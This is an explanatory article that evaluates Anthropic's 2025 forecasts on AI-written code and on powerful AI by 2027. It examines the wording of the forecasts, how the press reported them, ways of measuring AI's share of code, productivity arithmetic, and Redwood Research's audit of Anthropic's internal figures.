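# Anthropic's forecasts that AI would write nearly all code and that powerful AI would arrive by 2027

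## Background to the two forecasts

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 6 March 2025, it told the US government that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The term roughly means a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. As of December 2026, the coding deadlines have passed and the earliest date for powerful AI has arrived.

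Amodei made the coding forecast while answering a question about jobs, before about 150 people in a hall and another 350 online. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic (2025) made the other forecast in a written submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI action plan. A word such as "could" is probably more deliberate in the submission than in an answer given on stage, because several people normally work on a policy submission.

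### The company and the people who speak for it

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and did cancer research at Stanford before moving to Baidu and then Google, according to Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of today's chatbots. In December 2020 he and six colleagues left to start Anthropic.

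At CFR, Amodei explained that break partly in terms of forecasting. The group had noticed that AI models improved steadily with more computing power and data, and it bet that they would go on improving even when a single model cost billions of dollars to train. It also thought that OpenAI's leaders did not take the consequences seriously enough. Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and others had predicted that within five years models would bring in billions of dollars and help people write code. Both predictions had broadly come true by the time he spoke, and he offered this as a reason to believe the new ones. However, this is his own recollection, and people tend to remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones.

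Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In November 2026 the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Just before the listing, Mint expected each of the seven founders to hold a stake worth around $18 billion.

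Anthropic sells the technology it makes forecasts about, and customers and investors who believe that AI will soon write nearly all code have a reason to pay now. This doesn't show that Amodei disbelieved what he said. He told CFR that people would spend ten years laughing at him if the technology stalled, and a chief executive who gives dates does run that risk. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence wherever its own figures favour it.

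Three other people at Anthropic made statements relevant to the two forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former technology journalist, was head of policy until March 2026, when he became head of public benefit, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*. In that role he leads the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to tell the public what it learns about the risks of advanced AI. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, is chief science officer and a theoretical physicist who has taught at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. Boris Cherny, who is not a founder, heads Claude Code, the company's coding product. His job gives him unusually close knowledge of AI-written code and also makes him responsible for the product's success.

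### Four terms

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict which fragment of text comes next. During training, a computer adjusts billions of the model's numbers to improve those predictions, and later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. Program code is also text, so a model can draft programs as well as letters. Amodei told CFR that developers grow such models more than they build them, and that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. That uncertainty is largely compatible with his giving a timetable in months, since one can extrapolate a trend without knowing what the next model in particular will be good at.

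On its own, a language model only produces text, which a programmer must copy into a file and run. A coding agent adds software that lets the model edit files, run commands, test its changes, read the error messages and try again. This affects any count of how much code AI wrote and how much people wrote. With older autocomplete tools, a programmer accepts or rejects suggestions about a line at a time, but an agent's user may not look at the code until the whole change is finished.

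Scaling laws describe how a model's performance depends on what developers put into training it. Kaplan, then a research consultant at OpenAI, set them out with colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which, according to Mint's summary, covers computing power, training data and the number of mathematical variables in the model. The model's error at predicting text follows a power law, proportional to X^(−a), where X is one of those inputs and a is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in one input therefore cuts the error by roughly the same percentage, as long as the others do not run short.

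Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing inputs, which is why Amodei speaks of models that once cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and later ones that cost billions. A scaling law does not specify when those inputs will be available, so forecasting a date such as late 2026 requires assuming how quickly the money and chips will arrive. It also requires assuming that lower error will continue to produce useful abilities.

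A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon at that rate fails about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes to finish one.

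### What coding tools could do in March 2025

Anthropic released new coding products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, on 24 February 2025, exactly two weeks before Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek already had such models, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out on the day of the release in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.

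Claude Code was Anthropic's first coding agent. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, use command-line tools, and send finished changes to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The programmer typed requests into a terminal and could follow each step. Anthropic reported that in early testing, Claude Code completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. This figure can't be treated as a time horizon because Anthropic gave no success rate, and Claude Code may have failed many other tasks of the same length.

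The product was also unfinished. Anthropic offered it only as a "limited research preview" and planned to spend the following weeks making tool calls more reliable and adding support for long-running commands. Early users presumably had trouble with both.

Most of the evidence for the tool's quality came from the seller or its customers. Anthropic reported praise from several software companies, including Cursor, Replit and Canva, and a leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to resolve real software issues. Such a score is decent evidence that a model can fix selected problems, but poor evidence about the AI share of code, meaning the share of a stated body of code that AI wrote. That share also depends on how many programmers use the tools, what kind of work they use them for, and how much of the output they keep. A jump to 90 percent within half a year would have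 required rapid adoption as well as better agents, at least if "code" meant code in general. Amodei said that even then, a human programmer would still specify the program, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

### Forecasts, targets and possibility claims

Much of the later dispute is about whether Anthropic and Amodei had stated a forecast, a target or a possibility. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, and a target is what someone aims to bring about. Someone who uses words such as "could" or "as early as" claims only that an outcome is possible, which is a much weaker commitment than either.

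In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which is a flat forecast. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about a year after the end of 2027. Anthropic also wrote that it anticipates that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. This is closer to a possibility claim, although "anticipates" suggests a forecast, and "as soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one. Anthropic also urged the government to adopt a target of 50 additional gigawatts of electric power for the AI industry by 2027.

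The flat forecast will be wrong if nobody has built powerful AI by January 2029. If 2027 ends without it, Anthropic can truthfully reply that it had only said "could". But a company that asks a government to prepare for something by a certain date still implies that the chance is large enough to be worth preparing for, and a critic may fairly ask whether the evidence available in March 2025 supported such a chance. If powerful AI does arrive by the end of 2027, Anthropic would deserve less credit than if it had said "will", because it made a less risky claim.

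A missed target counts against the plan or the effort behind it, and people often set targets that they do not expect to reach. Even a single number can be hard to classify as a target or a forecast. At CFR, Amodei gave the same fifty gigawatts as an estimate of what the industry would probably need by 2027 to run the kind of AI he was describing. Developers also have some control over whether their own forecasts come true. When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company slows down for that reason, the forecast date for powerful AI may turn out to be wrong even though the technical reasoning behind it was sound.

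Amodei predicted, with an "I think", that AI would write 90 percent of code, but he described AI writing essentially all code only as a possibility. He gave no probability for either. He did mention a confidence of "70 or 80 percent" at CFR, but for another prediction, that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. It is unclear whether he meant that number to cover the dates or only the general direction, since the failure he went on to describe was one in which the technology stops improving altogether.

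### The order of judging a dated forecast

Judging a dated forecast works best in a fixed order, because doing a later step first makes it easy to fool oneself. The first step is to establish who said what, on which day and with which hedges, and to add the stated interval to that day. The resulting calendar dates are the forecast's implied window.

The next step is to choose the measure, which for the coding forecast means specifying which code to count. This could be all the code that people and machines produce anywhere, or only one company's merged code, meaning code it has accepted into a shared code base or deployed. The judge has to choose before seeing the numbers, because someone who already knows that one figure reaches 90 percent and another falls short will be tempted to pick the measure that gives their preferred answer.

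The evidence comes next. It should describe the period the forecast implies, not a later month when the tools were better. Where possible, it should come from people with no stake in the result.

Forecasts are easiest to score when they include a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who said 75 percent scores about 0.06 if the event happens and about 0.56 if it does not, and someone who claimed certainty and was wrong scores 1. A forecast without a probability, such as the coding forecast, has to be judged in words, and the claim that AI would write 90 percent of code may be judged differently from the claim that it would write "essentially all" of it.

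The last step is to check whether the speaker later changed the claim. People should revise a forecast when they learn something new, but the revised claim is a new forecast with its own date, and it doesn't change whether the old one came true.

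## Reading the coding forecast of March 2025

Amodei gave the coding forecast as an example in an answer about employment. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, had asked where he stood between a future in which people can do far more than they can now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa collecting a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two. He talked first about curing diseases and then about jobs, about which he had "a fair amount of concern". He chose programming as his example because AI was making some of its fastest progress there.

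According to the CFR transcript, he said that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding mid-sentence, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" with AI writing "essentially all of the code". CFR marks the transcript as uncorrected, but the wording is probably right, because Business Insider printed nearly the same words at the time, in a report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026).

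### What the two sentences commit him to

"Is writing" describes an activity under way, so the forecast concerns new code and excludes code that people had written before 2025. The verb also indicates only who produces the text, not how valuable the code is or how much working time AI saves.

In an online discussion thread titled *Dario Amodei*, participants disagreed about how to measure the amount of code in the forecast. One took it to mean the number of lines, which they considered a fairly natural measure. Another objected that a trivial script can generate any number of lines, and preferred to count code that big technology companies had merged. The first then suggested "economically useful code", since Amodei had been talking about jobs. Lines of code seem closest to his words, though he can hardly have meant to include lines that nobody would ever use.

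The two sentences differ in strength. "I think we'll be there" states an expectation. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to quantify that expectation. Someone who says "three to six months" plausibly thinks the event is about as likely to come before the middle of that range as after it, which would make Amodei's median 4.5 months. On this basis, the article suggests that he saw around a 65 percent chance of the event happening within six months.

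That estimate may understate his confidence. If he meant the range to cover 80 percent of the possibilities, with 10 percent on either side, he was giving the forecast a 90 percent chance of coming true within six months. The transcript doesn't show which interpretation he had in mind, if he had either. But on both, he thought it more likely than not that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within six months, and it is fair to hold him to that.

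"We may be in a world" is a claim about what is possible, so it is as hard to refute as the "could" in Anthropic's submission on powerful AI. "Essentially all" is also hard to test because he gave no number for it. Two people could agree that AI wrote 96 percent of some body of code and still disagree about whether that was essentially all of it.

Amodei spoke on 10 March 2025, so his forecast implies that AI would reach 90 percent of code between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and essentially all code by 10 March 2026. This counts the twelve months from the day he spoke, as journalists did, because the interval he had just given plainly started then. Strictly, "and then in twelve months" could also mean twelve months after AI reached 90 percent, which would move the second date to the summer of 2026. Spoken intervals are approximate, so the forecast should still count as correct if AI reached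 90 percent a week or two after 10 September, but not if it did so in January 2026.

### What he left to programmers

Amodei immediately qualified the forecast, saying that programmers would still have to specify what the program must do, decide on the overall design, work out how the new code fits with code that others have written, and judge whether the design is secure. A company might therefore still need its programmers even if AI wrote essentially all the code, so whether programmers keep their jobs is not evidence of whether the forecast came true.

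The qualification matters because writing 90 percent of the code is far from doing 90 percent of the job. Shibu (2025), in *I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, reports that some software developers on Reddit estimate that writing code is about half of their job or more. A programmer who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code would still spend 2 hours on it if AI took over 90 percent of the writing. The week's work would then take 22 hours, making the programmer about 1.8 times as productive. If AI took over all of the writing, the work would take 20 hours and productivity would only double. This calculation is rough because it relies on Reddit estimates, which are weak evidence, and ignores the time needed to check what the AI wrote.

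Amodei similarly thought that human productivity would rise as long as small parts of the job remained that AI was not good at. He called comparative advantage, the economic principle that people can gain by focusing on the work where they are least outmatched even when a rival is better at everything, "a very powerful tool".

He didn't expect this to last. "All those little islands" would eventually "get picked off by AI systems", he said, until AI could do everything that humans can, and he thought the same would happen in every industry. He preferred this to AI suddenly doing a random half of all jobs, because society would then be telling half of its people that they were useless. The twelve months apply only to writing code. The closest he came to giving a date for specification, design and security was a remark earlier that evening that AI would be able to do basically any remote work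 in two, three or maybe four years.

### How the press reported it

Journalists that week generally kept the point that programmers would still have work to do. They were less careful with "may".

*Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published by Fortune on 13 March, correctly quotes the sentence about essentially all code in the body of the article. But according to the photo caption, Amodei said that AI will be writing all code by "this time next year", and according to a summary line at the top, technology leaders warn that AI will be doing all new coding "within months". The article also reports that AI may "soon" take over the programmer's remaining tasks, but Amodei said "eventually".

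Shibu made the same change a day later. The article's summary says that "AI will write all code for software engineers within a year", and its text says that AI will write "every line of code" in that time. The next paragraph quotes Amodei as saying "may".

These versions replaced "may" with "will", which turned a possibility into a forecast. They also replaced "essentially all" with "all" or "every line", which left no room for exceptions, so a single function typed by a person in March 2026 would prove him wrong. Both articles include the accurate quotation, but many readers see only the headline, the caption and the summary. These have to be short, which may explain the change better than any wish to exaggerate.

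TechSpot, a technology news site, erred in the other direction. It reported a forecast that AI "could generate up to 90 percent of code" within three to six months. Amodei had made the claim more firmly, and "up to" turned his 90 percent into a maximum, so even a 30 percent share would have fit TechSpot's version.

The stronger wording also appeared outside the press. Stanford (2025), in a handout dated 11 April, asked readers to evaluate a claim about how many software engineers there would be in 2028. The evidence listed included a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI "will write" essentially all code within twelve months. The difference between "may" and "will" matters in a forecasting exercise. Redwood Research also notes that people often misinterpret this part of what Amodei said.

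### Whose code he meant

Amodei never said whose code AI would write. Some readers think he meant code at Anthropic, and others think he meant code in general.

The best textual evidence for the Anthropic reading is the phrase "what we are finding", which he used to introduce the forecast. It sounds like a report from inside a company, and Anthropic had released its first coding agent two weeks earlier, so he would naturally have had his own engineers in mind. He also repeatedly used "we" for Anthropic that evening, as when he described research that "we released" on how customers use Claude.

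This reading is also more plausible. According to Fore, Google's chief executive had said that AI wrote more than 25 percent of the company's new code. For AI to write 90 percent of the world's code by September, the worldwide share would have had to rise within six months to far above that of Google, one of the leading AI developers. A single company that builds the tools could move much faster. Redwood Research adopts the Anthropic reading for this kind of reason and calls it the charitable one, but accepts that one could reasonably apply the forecast to all professional software engineering.

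The argument that Amodei meant code in general, not just Anthropic's, starts with his wording. He said that "AI" would write "the code", without naming Claude or limiting whose code he meant. He went on to describe the work of "the programmer" and "a human programmer", not of Anthropic's engineers. He was answering a question about employment across the economy, and he presented coding as one area among others in which AI was advancing, then extended the argument to every industry. Froman would have learned little about the wider economy from a forecast covering only one company with an unusual interest in AI.

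Amodei's use of "we" is also weaker evidence than it seems that his forecast was only about Anthropic. In the CFR transcript, "we" sometimes means Anthropic, but he also speaks of "we, the field", and he means society when he says "we're all going to have to have that conversation" about usefulness. The "we" in "we may be in a world" can hardly mean only Anthropic's staff. And "what we are finding" gives the source of an observation without limiting its subject. A doctor who says "what we are finding is that patients recover faster at home" isn't talking only about her own hospital's patients.

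People at the time seem to have understood him to mean code in general, not only Anthropic's. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, answered the next day at the SXSW festival that AI could write "more like 20-30% of the code", which would be an odd reply to a claim about Anthropic's internal practice. Fore wrote of "all the code produced". Later commentary in The Information and Daring Fireball also took the forecast to cover all code.

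The general reading is stronger. Amodei told his audience several times that evening that what he was saying would sound crazy, so the implausibility of a claim is poor evidence that he meant something milder. His later defence, summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, was that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and that people had read too much into it. This may be an honest account of what he had in mind, but his listeners in March 2025 had only his words to go on. "All code" does need a sensible limit. Since his answer was about jobs, the best limit is the code that programmers produce in their work, at any employer.

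The Anthropic reading may also be less charitable than it looks. A participant in the *Dario Amodei* thread expected the AI share of code to be highest at companies doing routine work, with a lot of boilerplate (standard code that changes little between programs), and much lower at companies building something new. The same participant conceded that Anthropic's staff have special reasons to use Claude and can adopt it more easily than anyone else. Those advantages probably matter more than the kind of work a company does, at least in the first months after a new tool appears. Anthropic's own code is therefore worth checking as an easier test than the one Amodei described. If AI wrote less than 90 percent of the code there by September 2025, it is hard to see how it could have reached 90 percent across the software industry.

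## Choosing what to count as AI-written code

One has to decide how to count code, as well as whose code the forecast covers. The AI share may differ widely depending on whether one counts lines, saved changes or characters typed, even for the same company in the same month.

### Merged lines

Merged lines are the most familiar unit. A company knows how many lines it merged, but it has to work out who wrote each one. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, records which account submitted a line, but not whether a person or a model wrote it.

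Claude Code's dashboard for business customers fills that gap using session logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, when someone merges a change, the system looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. It then compares the added lines with Claude's output, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. It leaves out build output, other files that ordinary programs generate, and very short lines, such as a lone closing bracket.

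Anthropic calls the result a deliberate underestimate, because lines from an older session or a competitor's tool do not count toward it. Anthropic's own published share has similar faults. According to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, the company's records have gaps, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote either. Both lower the AI share. Wordy code raises it, because a line of boilerplate counts as much as a line that took careful thought.

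### Commits and pull requests

Outsiders can't see a company's session logs, so researchers who study public code often count commits instead. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message, and coding agents often add a tag to that message naming themselves as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identifies AI commits from these tags and from each commit's author name, email address and account.

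Such counts miss a lot. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public projects. They warn that tagged commits are only a lower bound on what agents did, because the tags are optional and users can remove them. They also hid the tags and tried to recognise the agents' commits from their content. About 6 percent of the commits in the test had an agent's tag. Only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged had one, so it is hard to make up for missing tags afterwards.

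Tags can also overstate how much code AI wrote. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a setting that names its AI assistant, Copilot, as co-author, and the default changed from "off" to "all" on 16 April 2026, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that the tag appeared even for developers who had turned off the AI features. Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools is even less reliable. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found 13,617 commits that mentioned such a tool, but only 31 percent included a clear statement that AI had written or helped with the code. Most of the others had messages like "add Copilot support".

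AI's share of commits can differ from its share of lines. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit from the same period changed 21, which suggests that counting commits understates AI's contribution. But dividing the total lines by the total commits gives a mean of about 635 lines for Claude Code and 720 for people. A few very large human commits must account for the reversal.

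A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits. Anthropic's dashboard counts a pull request as made with Claude Code if at least one line in it came from Claude Code. This is a reasonable way to track how many people use the tool, but the percentage of pull requests counted can be very high even when AI wrote very little of the code.

### Characters typed

Code editors can record authorship as it happens. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) divided the number of characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand. The result in June 2024 was 50 percent. That is about twice the figure Fore reported in March 2025, when he wrote that Google's chief executive had said AI wrote "more than 25 percent" of new code. The 50 percent figure may be higher partly because it leaves out pasted text,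 which still ends up in the code.

Cognition, which sells the Windsurf code editor, uses a similar measure. Its *Percentage of Code Written* explains that Windsurf counts bytes of new code when a programmer makes a commit, which excludes AI text the programmer has already deleted. Windsurf also counts documentation and toy projects, which both raise the figure.

Until 12 June 2025, Windsurf counted only accepted autocomplete suggestions as AI-written code and left out everything its coding agent wrote. Most customers saw AI shares of 30 to 50 percent. Once the agent's edits counted, Cognition told customers to expect at least 85 percent, and often more than 95. The new method was better, but it took effect two days after the start of the period in which Anthropic's forecast implied AI would be writing 90 percent of code. A manager watching the dashboard could therefore have seen the share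 reach the forecast level overnight without any change in how the programmers worked.

Cursor, a rival editor, has also changed how it calculates its figure. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, figures for past periods may now look different. Automatic formatting can break the tracking, as can committing the code from a different computer than the one where the AI wrote it.

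### Scripts that run once

Programmers also write useful code that never enters a shared code base, such as a script that draws a chart for one meeting. AI is well suited to this work because nobody has to maintain the result. One engineer quoted in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) said that throwaway code "goes straight to Claude".

Such scripts don't appear in merge records, so counting them requires session logs or people's own estimates. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind that study, asked staff to estimate what percentage of their work involved Claude, in bands of 20 points. The top band ran from 80 to 100 percent, so no answer could show whether someone had passed 90 percent. Work that "involves Claude" is also a much broader category than code that Claude wrote.

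### Shared authorship and extra code

Accepted autocomplete suggestions should count as AI-written because the forecast was about who writes the code, although this credits AI with some lines the programmer had already worked out. The choice makes little difference to the verdict. At Cognition, Windsurf's products without an agent reached only 41 percent, so autocomplete alone fell far short of 90 percent.

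AI code that a person edits is harder to classify. Suppose Claude writes a line of 100 characters and a programmer rewrites 30 of them. Under Cognition's rule, AI gets credit for 70 characters and the programmer for 30. Under Anthropic's dashboard rule, Claude gets no credit, because more than 20 percent of the line has changed. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that scores the similarity between the old and new versions and still credits AI if the score is above 0.75. This way, renaming a variable doesn't turn an AI line into a human one. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) calculates the proportion of the AI's text that remains, instead of crediting AI with all or none of it. That seems fairest, but it requires a record of every edit, which few companies are likely to keep.

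Some AI-written code would not have been written at all without AI. In August 2025, within the implied window, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Daring Fireball suggested in March 2026 that people might be writing about as many lines as a year earlier, with AI adding ten times as many on top. AI would then have written 91 percent of the code without replacing any human-written lines. That would still satisfy the forecast, which didn't require AI-written code to replace anything, but we could learn very little from it about jobs.

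### An invented example

A hypothetical company merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, and AI wrote 5,000 of them, or 50 percent. Its staff also use 40,000 lines of one-off scripts that month, of which AI wrote 39,500. Including the scripts raises the AI share to 89 percent, or 44,500 of 50,000 lines.

Suppose also that the merged lines arrived in 100 pull requests, 95 of which contained at least one AI-written line. The company could now truthfully announce 50, 89 or 95 percent. A reader who saw only the announcement could not tell which measure the company had used.

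### Why a 90 percent share does not mean tenfold output

The calculation from the Reddit estimates, in which a programmer became about 1.8 times as productive, is one case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to organisations. It gives the speed-up S for a job in which only one part becomes faster:

S = 1/((1−p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of working time spent writing code, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the job, 1−p, takes as long as before, while writing time falls from p to p/k. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the same work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so the overall speedup S is about 1.37.

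Estimates of p vary because people define coding differently. Microsoft developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) reported spending about 11 percent of their week on coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure of more than 60 percent for a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

| Share of time spent writing code (p) | Speed-up if writing is 10 times faster | Speed-up if writing takes no time |
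|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (Microsoft developers) | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.30 (the example above) | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.50 (the Reddit estimates) | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 (the broad definition) | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, S could reach 10 only if writing code had filled at least 90 percent of the working week.

Setting k at 10 for a 90 percent share is probably generous, because it assumes that the tenth of the code people still write used to take a tenth of the writing time. Cognition points out that this part tends to be core logic, which takes disproportionately long. If that tenth had taken half of the writing time, k would be 2, and with p = 0.3 the speed-up would be 1.18.

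Redwood Research's article includes a guess that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code. One reader objected that a speed-up below fourfold would be surprising, because it would mean merged code had become much worse. But the speed-up could be small without worse code if writing code was a modest part of the job. With k = 10, a fourfold speed-up requires p to be about 0.83, far above even the broad estimate.

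The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, includes screen recordings of developers working on 74 tasks. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it reviewing AI output, writing prompts and waiting. If such activities add 10 percent of the original working time, the speed-up in the main example falls from 1.37 to 1.20. If they add more than 27 percent, the programmer is slower than without AI.

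The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they do more of whatever AI speeds up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half on four pull requests. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33 percent, which matches the formula for p = 0.5 and k = 2. But the engineer still works eight hours and completes four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, that would have taken twelve hours, so the gain looks like 50 percent.

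Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two figures. The formula leaves out the benefit of the four additional pull requests, while the 50 percent figure counts them at the full time they would have taken without AI, although the engineer hadn't thought them worth that much time. The gap can become very large. METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and many one-off scripts probably qualify. They can greatly raise the AI share of code while adding little value.

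### Greenblatt's criterion

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research article in October 2025, had to settle most of these questions to judge the forecast. He counts code written at Anthropic for work that its employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done. He would probably measure this by merged code.

His criterion excludes code that models produce during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It also excludes synthetic data, which AI generates for training other models. Both could be so large that they push the AI share towards 100 percent regardless of what the engineers were doing. He probably also excludes one-off code that nobody merges, though he would include some of it if it were easier to measure.

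Greenblatt treats the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning as synthetic data if AI mass-produces them, but counts the code if AI develops a task the way an employee plausibly might have. Extra code also counts, even in large quantities, if it is the sort of thing people at the company might have written, such as a web page for viewing experiment results.

Greenblatt published the criterion after the window had closed, when he already believed that Anthropic was well short of 90 percent on merged lines and probably much closer on all useful code. Someone defending Amodei could therefore object that the choice of measure decided the verdict. But Greenblatt's reason for the criterion doesn't depend on the result. When people talk about how much code an engineer has written, they don't normally include scripts that ran once. He accepts that the broader measure would be reasonable if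 a speaker made clear that he was using it, which Amodei had not done at CFR.

Merged lines are the better main measure, mostly because someone decided to keep them and the total is on record. But "the code" could also include scripts that programmers write at work, so a broader figure deserves some weight if its source explains how it was measured. Counting merged lines also works for other employers, most of which don't train models and so have little training output to exclude.

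## Checking Anthropic's own figures

In its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released Claude Code. Even at Anthropic, where the forecast was easiest to meet, that share would have had to rise to 90 percent in little more than half a year.

The later figures come from interviews, a post on X, a spokesperson, a company article and a share prospectus. They rarely cover the same body of code, and most came with no explanation of how they were calculated.

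### Amodei's remarks in autumn 2025

In September 2025, as the implied window was closing, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", a remark quoted by Redwood Research. He didn't explain how this was measured. The three numbers could be a range across teams or a rough guess at the average. People would still be writing 30 percent of the code at the low end, but only 10 percent at the high end.

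He added that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right to reject that objection, since he had told CFR that programmers would still do specification and design. But a range starting at 70 percent suggests that AI's share of the code had not reached 90 percent, at least across the whole company.

Anthropic's staff study from August 2025 also casts doubt on the 90 percent figure. It combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and internal usage data. Staff reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, and 37 percent routinely used it to build new features, according to Kawasaki's Japanese article *AI Used in 60% of Work, Productivity Up 50%*. New features presumably account for a large part of a company's new code. The survey can't rule out a 90 percent share, because the heaviest users may also have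 produced most of the code, but output would have to be very unevenly spread among staff.

Amodei went further in an October 2025 interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He recalled predicting that AI models would write 90 percent of code within six months. He said some people thought he had been wrong, but that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said it was "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

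That reply is a much weaker claim. If AI wrote 90 percent of the code on half of a company's teams and 40 percent on the other half, and every team produced the same amount of code, AI's share for the whole company would be 65 percent. Several news articles nevertheless reported that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Amodei had brought up the forecast himself to say that it had come true, which makes the loose number harder to excuse than it would usually be in a live conversation.

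### Greenblatt's audit

Greenblatt wrote his article for Redwood Research in response to those reports, a little over seven months after the forecast. His appendix lists as sources the original CFR answer, the September remark, the Benioff interview, private discussions with Anthropic employees, and a claim that another employee made at The Curve, an AI conference. That employee said that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt came to regard as "straightforwardly false".

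He concluded that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams, but thought the average across the company was much lower, "more like 50%". He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 when counting any code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once, though this was hard to measure.

The 50 percent estimate is the best outside figure for that autumn, but it is fairly weak evidence. The public items on his list only repeat the forecast or the claim he was checking, so the number must rest mostly on private discussions that nobody else can examine. He gives no margin of error. He also discloses that he had predicted the forecast would fail, so he was judging his own prediction along with Amodei's. However, he had access to people who worked at Anthropic, he stated what he was counting, and his estimate would have to be 40 percentage points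 too low for the forecast to have come true for merged lines of code.

Greenblatt expected AI to write 90 percent of Anthropic's code, on a reasonable definition, between December 2025 and June 2026, which is 9 to 15 months after the forecast. He also guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down his own probabilities. This score compares two forecasters by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei gave a 65 percent chance to success within six months, and so 35 percent to failure. Someone who had put failure at 75 percent would win log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. Even someone certain of failure would have won only about 1.5 bits, so Amodei's loss on this one question was modest.

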